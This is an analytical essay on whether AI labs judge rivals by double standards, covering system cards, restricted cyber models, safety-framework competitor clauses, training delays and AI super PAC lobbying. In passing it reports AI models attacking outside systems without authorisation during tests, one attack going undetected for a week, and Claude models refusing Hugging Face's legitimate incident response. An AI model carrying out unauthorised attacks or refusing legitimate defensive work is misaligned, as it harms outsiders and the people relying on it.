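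A lab that tests a model and publishes late exposes the public to less danger than a lab that never tests it, but outsiders can't easily tell which has happened until the lab publishes a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had run dangerous-capability tests, though he gave no results. Marks therefore went beyond the evidence when he wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety before deployment. He made a fairer complaint in another post, where he wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Barak wrote only that it was "unclear" whether xAI had done any safety training.

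An outside critic had been just as harsh about Google. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter issue on AI policy, called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". "Have issues" sounds lenient by comparison. Google had made the White House promise and xAI had not, though both had signed a later set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Someone who cares most about broken promises could therefore reasonably think Google's lapse was worse, while someone who cares most about what a model will help people do would think Grok 4 was worse.

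Barak's complaint about the missing card also applied, on its face, to GPT-4.1, which his employer, OpenAI, had released three months earlier. Al-Sibai does not quote him on that model. Barak could reasonably have answered that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier, whereas xAI advertised Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. That answer would have been stronger if OpenAI's staff had offered it unprompted while criticising xAI.

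Anthropic had also released a model without a system card. It launched the first Claude without one in March 2023, although OpenAI published a card for GPT-4 the same day. Anthropic's announcement described Claude as helpful, honest and harmless, and the company published its first card with Claude 2 in July. So an Anthropic researcher called it "reckless" for a rival to omit a system card, though his own company had described a similar release to customers in much friendlier terms.

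Most of that difference has an innocent explanation. The 2023 Claude was far less capable than Grok 4, and the labs had not yet made their promises in Washington and Seoul. Marks appealed to "industry best practices", which hardly existed when Anthropic launched its first model, and he didn't write the 2023 announcement. Anthropic people judged a rival more harshly for a comparable omission, but this is weak evidence that they used a different standard. The comparison would have been a much better test if Anthropic had released a frontier Claude without a system card in 2025.

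### Musk on Gemini and Grok

Musk criticized a rival's failure and later had to explain one at xAI. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and Google suspended its ability to create images of people. Musk wrote that the episode exposed Google's "racist, anti-civilizational programming". When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, he said it had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please.

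Musk blamed Google's failure on what the company believed, and Grok's on users manipulating it. This is very close to group-serving attribution. xAI apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". But Nolan reports that when Grok 4 then gave "MechaHitler" as its surname, xAI blamed a web search that had picked up a viral meme.

The causes were more similar than Musk's descriptions suggested, since each company had pushed its chatbot too far in a direction it favoured. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and later traced the Hitler posts partly to instructions of this kind. If Gemini's instructions revealed Google's values, the same reasoning makes Grok's instructions evidence about xAI's.

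Google and xAI both responded within days, Google by suspending its feature and xAI by correcting its mistake, though Musk might reply that Google's bias was deliberate and lasting. A double standard explains his reactions better than a real difference between the cases does, but so might a strategic motive, since he was promoting Grok as the alternative to "woke" chatbots. His posts are also weak evidence of what xAI's engineers thought. Some of them may have been uneasy that the lab published no safety tests when Musk had warned since 2014 that AI threatened humanity.

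### Who could use Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models

The dispute over Mythos is the best-documented case because both companies published their access rules and reasons within a few weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated April 7, gives a "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for withholding the model. It could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic thought attackers would benefit if everyone had access.

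Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It also judged that the model's catastrophic risks remained low. An admirer could see the voluntary restriction as more caution than Anthropic's rules demanded, while Altman could see it as a choice to make an announcement that would attract attention.

OpenAI's restrictions came in two steps, and they differed from each other as well as from Anthropic's.

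| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 7 | April 14 | April 30 |
| Could the public use the underlying model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who got the restricted model | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Main reason for restricting it | Its hacking ability | Its readiness to help with risky security work | The same |

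Only those working with Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, and the company's terms limited the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, according to its *Project Glasswing*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) OpenAI wanted its wider programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison noted that people could identify themselves with a photo of a government ID.

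On May 7, OpenAI gave an example of what each access level allows when a security worker wants to check whether a company has fixed a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and offers a safer check. For a verified defender using Trusted Access, the same model writes working exploit code but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it, so OpenAI combined that model with stricter verification and monitoring.

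### OpenAI's account of the difference

In an April 14 announcement, a week before the podcast on which Altman spoke of fear-based marketing, OpenAI said it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time. It believed its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and that only versions trained to be more permissive needed tighter control.

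OpenAI had stated a relevant difference before Altman criticised Anthropic, so he didn't invent one afterwards to defend GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's announcement came a week after Anthropic's and may have been written with Mythos in mind, but Trusted Access existed before both launches.

The principle fits OpenAI's wider programme better than its most restricted models. OpenAI still had to decide who counted as a defender of critical infrastructure, and it initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted users. Even so, OpenAI took a more open approach than Anthropic, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

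This contrast alone supports only the claim that Anthropic was too restrictive. Altman's further claim about marketing needed evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger or cared more about publicity than about the threat from attackers.

Later tests don't suggest that Anthropic had made the danger up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had Mythos and GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos had completed it. Willison, who works for neither company, had also found the security risks credible and thought the extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

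The same result can also be used to argue that Anthropic was too cautious. A difference of one run in ten could easily be chance, so GPT-5.5 may have been about as capable as Mythos, and OpenAI had released it to the public with safeguards. Anthropic could perhaps have done the same if those safeguards worked, but if they didn't, OpenAI had taken the risk that Anthropic declined to take. A test of the models' capabilities doesn't show how well the safeguards on the public version hold up.

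OpenAI also warned in its April announcement that threat actors were already experimenting with AI, and that future models would soon exceed the best specialised models of the day. It had a commercial interest in such warnings because it was selling its models for cyber defence. If making a frightening claim while having a product to sell is enough to suspect a lab of marketing, the same suspicion applies to OpenAI.

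That makes Altman's remark about motive better evidence of a double standard than his preference for wider access. The remark resembles the answers of partisans in Waytz and colleagues' studies, who attributed worse motives to the other side than to their own. But strategy is also a good explanation for it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's revenue chief told employees in April that the company considered Anthropic's financial figures inflated, partly to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth. Belittling Mythos could also have been meant to reassure them.

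### The two approaches move closer together

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with safeguards covering hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. The new arrangement looked much more like OpenAI's, with a guarded model for everyone and a more permissive one, Mythos 5, for selected defenders.

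This could mean that Altman was right and the original restriction was unnecessary, but the timing doesn't settle the question. Anthropic had announced in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, and that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. A nine-week delay for that purpose is consistent with its stated reason. The delay also gave Anthropic nine weeks of publicity, so it doesn't rule out Altman's explanation.

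The US government then treated the two labs differently. Later in June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Yet Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its models, while OpenAI's update met little political resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration contributed. A test of double standards needs an impartial outside judge, and a government may not be one.

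*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that days later the government limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations. More organisations had received Mythos Preview. OpenAI objected to such controls as a lasting practice, applying to its own model roughly the principle Altman had used against Anthropic, that a small group should not control access to AI. The restriction also cost OpenAI potential sales, so the principle matched its commercial interest.

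### The limits on Astra

The clearest change came on September 1, when OpenAI announced that only a handful of partners would initially get GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI planned to release the model itself more widely but declined to name the organisations with full access. Anthropic had at least named its launch partners for Mythos Preview.

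OpenAI now gave nearly the same reason for limiting access to Astra as Anthropic had given in April for its own model. Under the right conditions, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. In one internal test, it found two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it wanted to help defenders while reducing the risk of misuse, and that it would expand access once it was confident in the model's safeguards.

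| | Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April | OpenAI on Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Finds and exploits unknown flaws on its own | Finds and exploits unknown flaws on its own |
| What the lab restricted | The whole model | The most advanced cyber capabilities |
| First users | Named launch partners and over 40 others | A handful of partners, including the US government |
| Role of the safety framework | Did not require the restriction | Astra reached its "critical" cyber threshold |

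Two of these rows support a defence of OpenAI. It planned to let the public use most of Astra's capabilities, and its Preparedness Framework already called for special precautions at the "critical" level. Anthropic's restriction was broader, and its own policy did not require it. Someone who objects to labs deciding case by case who may use AI could therefore accept the limits on Astra but not those on Mythos.

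That defence doesn't justify the charge of fear-based marketing. If a model's ability to attack software unaided is a good reason for OpenAI to limit access, it was at least a plausible reason for Anthropic. OpenAI also had money at stake, since it regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

OpenAI may have changed its mind between April and September. In July, models it was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week. It paused the training of new models for two weeks, strengthened its monitoring and delayed Astra. That experience could have made OpenAI more cautious, but it should also have made the company think better of Anthropic's earlier restrictions.

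The same incident supports part of Altman's original complaint, because restrictions meant to stop attackers also hindered a victim. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra too. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Forlini notes that it might also turn away people doing legitimate security work. An OpenAI employee who blames Anthropic for the refusals at Hugging Face would also have to blame her own lab for any similar refusals by Astra.

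## How labs have judged each other's scaling and promises to slow down

A lab that restricts access to a powerful model can still use it to speed up its own research, and rivals still learn that such a model is possible. Many critics therefore care less about who gets access than about how fast labs are developing AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all said that AI may be advancing too quickly, and all three companies have continued to train more capable models.

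### Early statements about speed

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also argued that safety researchers need the most capable models, since some dangers may appear only in them. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best existing AI. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The two documents don't strictly conflict, since a company can train a powerful model and keep its methods secret, but investors and safety researchers could easily come away with different ideas of what Anthropic intended.

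The difference became a public dispute in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat its peers on most of the usual tests. Some people in AI safety felt misled because they recalled Anthropic's leaders telling them privately that the company would keep up with the frontier without advancing it. Anthropic had published no such promise, and some listeners may have mistaken an intention for a commitment. Claude 3's advantage over GPT-4, by then a year old, was also small.

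Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first Claude for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". That reason no longer applied once OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic could then say it was joining a race that another company had started. This is a relevant difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, but every later entrant, including xAI, could say the same.

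Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI about two weeks earlier. When he announced the company in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

Musk did not break the letter's six-month pause. xAI released its first model that November, after the six months had passed, and it was weaker than GPT-4. But the signatories also wanted labs to build powerful systems only when they were confident of managing the risks, and that condition had no end date. xAI's release of Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card is hard to reconcile with it. Musk may have changed his mind about whether restraint could work. He also had a strategic reason to sign, since a pause at GPT-4's level would have held OpenAI back while a new company caught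 up.

### Racing and the "race to the top"

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to raise the whole industry's safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic does this by publishing safety techniques that others can copy, adopting responsible practices that attract talented people, and sharing its analyses of risk so that the public can oversee AI better. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

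Amodei also insists that the race to the top is not an attempt to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one, which would be the worse-rival argument. The strategy is meant to change how every lab behaves, and in principle a lab could pursue it from third place. He accepts this in a footnote, though he thinks it works better for the leader. He admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to improve other labs' behavior but also accelerates the field.

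To tell the two kinds of race apart, an outsider can look at whether rivals copy a lab's safety practices and whether the lab gives up some of its lead when safety requires it. The lab's spending doesn't distinguish them, because in both the lab buys chips, trains the strongest model it can and sells it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, which is some evidence that they copied it. But Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government had asked the leading labs to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's best evidence that it would slow down is its delay in releasing Mythos.

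Anthropic has also talked more like an ordinary competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after the White House issued an accord on superintelligence in 2026, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place". This contradicts Amodei's footnote, and OpenAI or xAI could use the same argument to justify their own scaling.

By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A lab that followed this rule would accept the worse-rival argument even when that argument favoured a competitor. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never applied the rule to Anthropic.

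Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the labs, proposes a stricter test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He isn't sure whether being able to build such a dangerous technology more safely than the competition makes it moral to do so. But he is confident that anyone who tries takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make them race. By that test, a lab's research record matters less than how hard it works for rules that would slow everyone down.

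### Clauses that depend on competitors

Labs make their most specific promises about slowing down in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a clause that lets them take fewer precautions if other labs do the same.

In 2023 Anthropic said it could loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it extended the exception to cover ordinary competitors.

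| Framework | When the lab may do less | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs do not adopt similar protections | Nothing tied to this clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the danger and stay more protective than the rival |

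Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy, published in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic (2026) lists four more revisions up to July.

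These clauses have a reasonable purpose. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone carry out a cyberattack, a careful lab protects few people by withholding a similar one, and it loses money and influence. A lab in the lead also loses less by delaying than one that is behind. But a lab has an incentive to tell customers it is leading and to doubt its lead when the policy would require a delay.

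A lab also has to judge how good its rival's safeguards are, and a small bias in that judgement could do a lot of damage. Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Birch, both have safeguards worth 8 out of 10. Each may relax its safeguards if the other's are weaker, provided its own remain slightly better. If they judge each other accurately, neither has grounds to relax. The next table shows what happens if each underrates the other by one point.

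| Lab that acts | What it believes about its rival | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch is at 7 | 7.1 |
| Birch | Alder is at 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Alder | Birch is at 5.2 | 5.3 |

Both labs have cut their safeguards by roughly a quarter or more, and after each of its own cuts, a lab still believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's other conditions would make a spiral of such cuts less likely, since it would have to announce each one and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Auditors who scored both labs on one scale could correct the labs' misjudgment of which is more careful.

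Each of the three labs wrote its clause as if it would be the careful one, responding to a less careful rival. None of the clauses covers the case where the lab's own weak safeguards give a rival an excuse to invoke its clause.

Much of the public criticism of these changes came from outsiders and former employees. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accused the company in April 2025 of quietly reducing its commitments. A lab that attacked a rival's clause would have had to defend its own. If the labs criticized each other's clauses only mildly, they may have been applying one standard to everybody, but they also all benefited from the same loophole.

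### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's reply

The most direct accusation of a double standard came in October 2026 from Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin was dissatisfied with how Anthropic had defended a draft federal safety bill it had shared with Congress, and on October 19 he posted a list of nine things the company had done in the past year. Amodei replied two days later (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

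Calvin argued that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same nine acts and treated them as proof of greed, according to a Chinese account of the exchange, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The table, based on Mowshowitz's summary, lists Calvin's items and Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
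| 2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
| 5. It gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk | It needed the flexibility |
| 6. It was the first lab to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on using models internally | The same |
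| 7. It told Congress that a misconfiguration explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | It could have handled this better |
| 8. It said "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| 9. It drafted a bill that would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | The same |

Amodei conceded that some of Calvin's examples "were mistakes by Anthropic" and took responsibility for them. But he attributed many of the others to the race to the top, which he said works far better for a company at the frontier.

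He then gave nine examples of his own, all things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business. It had helped to pass SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version. Its safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them and rivals used them as a selling point against Anthropic. It had Mythos-class models from February but did not make one generally available until June, and so "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

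Amodei also cited his June essay on AI regulation, Anthropic's support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its clash with the US Department of War. He then cited Anthropic's detailed safety reports and its plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which shareholders had not yet approved.

An act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, though the size of the sacrifice is hard to measure. A lab normally needs some weeks to test a model before releasing it, so not all of the four months was a sacrifice. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial but thinks other legitimate considerations forced its decisions in several cases.

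The two lists also differ in purpose, because Amodei was defending Anthropic's overall record, whereas Calvin was asking whether its staff would accept such a defence from OpenAI. OpenAI could make its own list, since by October it had paused training, delayed Astra, restricted Astra's most dangerous capabilities and set up a vetting programme for security workers. Anyone at Anthropic who thinks the company's sacrifices offset its mistakes should apply the same standard to OpenAI.

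Calvin's claim about Anthropic's staff is a guess about an imagined event, but OpenAI has done several of the things on his list. In 2025 it announced that it was developing its own chips with Broadcom, adopted a competitor clause and made commitments for computing power that Altman put at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. We can therefore check Calvin's claim against anything Anthropic's staff said about these acts.

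Amodei did criticise his rivals over computing power. In a Fortune interview, he asked whether a company could buy so many data centres that it over-leveraged itself, and answered that "some people are trying". He later called Anthropic's own deals ordinary business. He was mocking his rivals' finances, so the two remarks are consistent if Anthropic has enough revenue to pay for its contracts and those rivals don't. Calvin's objection was that more computing power speeds up a dangerous technology, and the quip isn't evidence that Amodei condemned his rivals for that.

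Amodei defends the first four items by saying they came before his call to slow down, which amounts to saying he changed his mind. It would be fair for him to make the same allowance for OpenAI's older deals. In November he proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such limits could still favour whichever lab is ahead when they take effect, but the same rule would bind Anthropic and its rivals.

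### Explaining the testing incidents

Calvin's seventh item is a good example of a lab attributing a problem to circumstances. During tests, Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders' computer systems. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation.

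A faulty set-up can explain how a model reached outside systems, but it doesn't fully explain what the model did there. The model may have taken everything it could reach to be part of the test, in which case the set-up explains much more. Anthropic was entitled to raise that possibility, but it had an obvious interest in the answer. It can correct a setting in a day, whereas misaligned goals would cast doubt on how it trains its models.

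OpenAI, by contrast, cited its own models' attack on Hugging Face as one of two developments that showed the growing risks of increasingly capable AI, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

This was more candid than Anthropic's letter, because OpenAI treated the incident as a sign of something dangerous in the models themselves. But OpenAI also described the problem as one with AI systems in general. A reader might conclude that any lab with a capable enough model would have had the same accident, when OpenAI's own containment and monitoring may have been part of the cause.

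The companies' different positions could also explain the contrast, even if people at both labs privately interpreted such incidents the same way. OpenAI's agents had harmed a well-known firm that could describe the attack publicly, so OpenAI would have struggled to present the matter as a technicality. Anthropic was writing to legislators who could regulate it, and its lawyers may have influenced the wording.

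Each lab was explaining only its own models, so neither explanation is a double standard by itself. Anthropic's staff would be applying a double standard if they blamed a setting for Claude's actions but took the Hugging Face attack as proof that OpenAI's models had bad goals.

### Calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic were already asking for restraint before the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), both published papers in June 2026 calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI. Within roughly the same two weeks, both also released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

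On June 10, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amodei published an essay proposing that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Altman had made the second accusation in April, and by June his own company was issuing similar warnings.

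A lab can call for everyone to slow down, yet refuse to slow down alone, without being inconsistent. Many people vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because their own contribution would achieve little unless others paid too. The comparison is weaker for a leading lab, which can affect the pace of the whole field by itself, as Amodei admits. But OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same thing in the same fortnight, so an employee who called one company's warnings sincere and the other's hypocritical would need to point to some other difference between them.

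In September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, applied the same standard to every lab, including his own. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His statement went against OpenAI's interest in moving fast, so it deserves more weight than a remark about a rival.

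Judging every lab alike can still be unfair. If one lab has much better monitoring than the others, the claim that no lab has done enough is true but hides the difference, which most benefits the labs with the weakest monitoring. Pachocki's position also allowed OpenAI to continue for a while, because he objected to maximum speed "for much longer" but not to the models it was training at the time.

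That same week Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing capacity, so a pause in training might have suited it commercially. Amodei said that having an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

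The leaders of both companies said they would welcome a mutual slowdown. If they meant it, and each wrongly expected the other to press ahead anyway, they were in Plous's perceptual dilemma. But neither man said how he thought the other would rank the outcomes.

Amodei was less even-handed about criticism of his own company. Soares writes that an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and he rejected Amodei's account almost immediately. Amodei may have misremembered the post, but the mistake favoured Anthropic.

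Altman passed up a chance to attack Anthropic on November 18, the day before it expected to begin trading on the stock market. Asked directly about its safety practices at a New York Times event, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He added that racing "in the fog of war" was bad and that more caution was needed now. The headline of Katz (2026), *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, includes only the first half of the quoted answer.

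Altman's full answer was fairer than the headline. He didn't claim to know Anthropic any better than it knew OpenAI, and, unlike with Mythos in April, he offered no theory about its motives. Given the timing, his doubt could still hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, but the interviewer had chosen the question. He might have become more careful after OpenAI's own incident, or he might have wanted to avoid attacking a competitor just before its listing.

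### The training delays

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

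The two companies also gave similar reasons. Amodei wanted the government to stop labs from building models beyond certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Altman and Brockman wrote that labs should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also defended competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, a position that may make it harder to reach an agreement on pace. Neither company called its own delay responsible while dismissing the other's as a trick.

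Anthropic's delay is more striking because in February it had given up its promise to stop unilaterally. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic employee might take this as proof of the company's greater foresight, while an OpenAI employee might reply that Anthropic had also had incidents and had waited longer to slow down. Both could have their facts right and still be selecting the ones that favour their employer.

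The six-week delay might also postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks if Anthropic's researchers keep running smaller experiments, since they can still find improvements to use once the big training run begins. Six weeks spent on better safeguards could still be valuable. But an Anthropic employee who dismissed OpenAI's two-week pause in August as a gesture would have to explain why this delay was more than that.

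## How labs have judged each other's lobbying

When Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training in November, they also called for laws that would hold every lab to similar standards. Lobbying is harder to compare than a delay, because two labs that each spend $20 million on politics may be trying to pass opposite laws.

Suppose one lab, Alder, pays for a campaign to make outside safety testing compulsory, and another, Birch, pays for one against it. An Alder engineer who praises her lab's campaign and condemns Birch's may do so because she thinks testing should be compulsory. Her verdict depends on the policy and not on her employer if she would side with Birch after the labs swapped campaigns.

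The standard a critic must apply to her own lab depends on whether she objects to the aim of a rival's lobbying or to the means, such as large donations, private access to lawmakers, hidden donors or pressure on critics. If she objects to hidden donors, she has to object to them on her own side too. If she objects only to the aim, she can consistently approve of the same methods in a better cause, but she has to speak up if her own lab later adopts that aim.

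### Rival funds for the midterm elections

Under American law, a super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it doesn't give them money directly or coordinate with their campaigns. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by about $100 million. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of its goals was to counter calls from AI "doomers". A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later.

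| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit |
| Money from the lab itself | None, according to OpenAI | $40 million, not for use in elections |
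| Spending on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Nonprofit arm that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists donations from Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On the other side, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, and Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million it raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

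In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from campaign finance records that the networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. Over 40% of it concerned Bores, a candidate for Congress who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In this contest, the most expensive one, the Anthropic-backed side spent nearly twice as much as the side backed by OpenAI's president. The split in the table comes from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

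Anthropic can reply that its own money did not pay for this. Anthropic (2026) said in July that neither of its two $20 million donations could be used to influence an election. That restriction is real, but if Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's gift let it spend other donors' money on candidates. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), of which Anthropic had provided no more than a quarter. The law does not require the group to name the other donors.

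When Anthropic (2026) announced the first donation, a $20 million gift, in February, it complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". The complaint involves no double standard, because Anthropic objected to the organizations' aim. It did not suggest that companies should stay out of politics, which would have contradicted its own gift.

Public First Action has consistently accused Leading the Future, a rival network, of privately fighting all regulation while claiming to want a federal standard, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. But Public First Action also withholds information from voters, since it does not name most of its donors. Its defenders could say that hiding an aim is worse than hiding a donor, because voters can judge an honest argument without knowing who paid for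 it. That distinction is fair, though voters often want to know who paid so that they can judge whether the argument is honest. This may be a double standard, but it would be that of a group Anthropic funds, and not necessarily of anyone at Anthropic.

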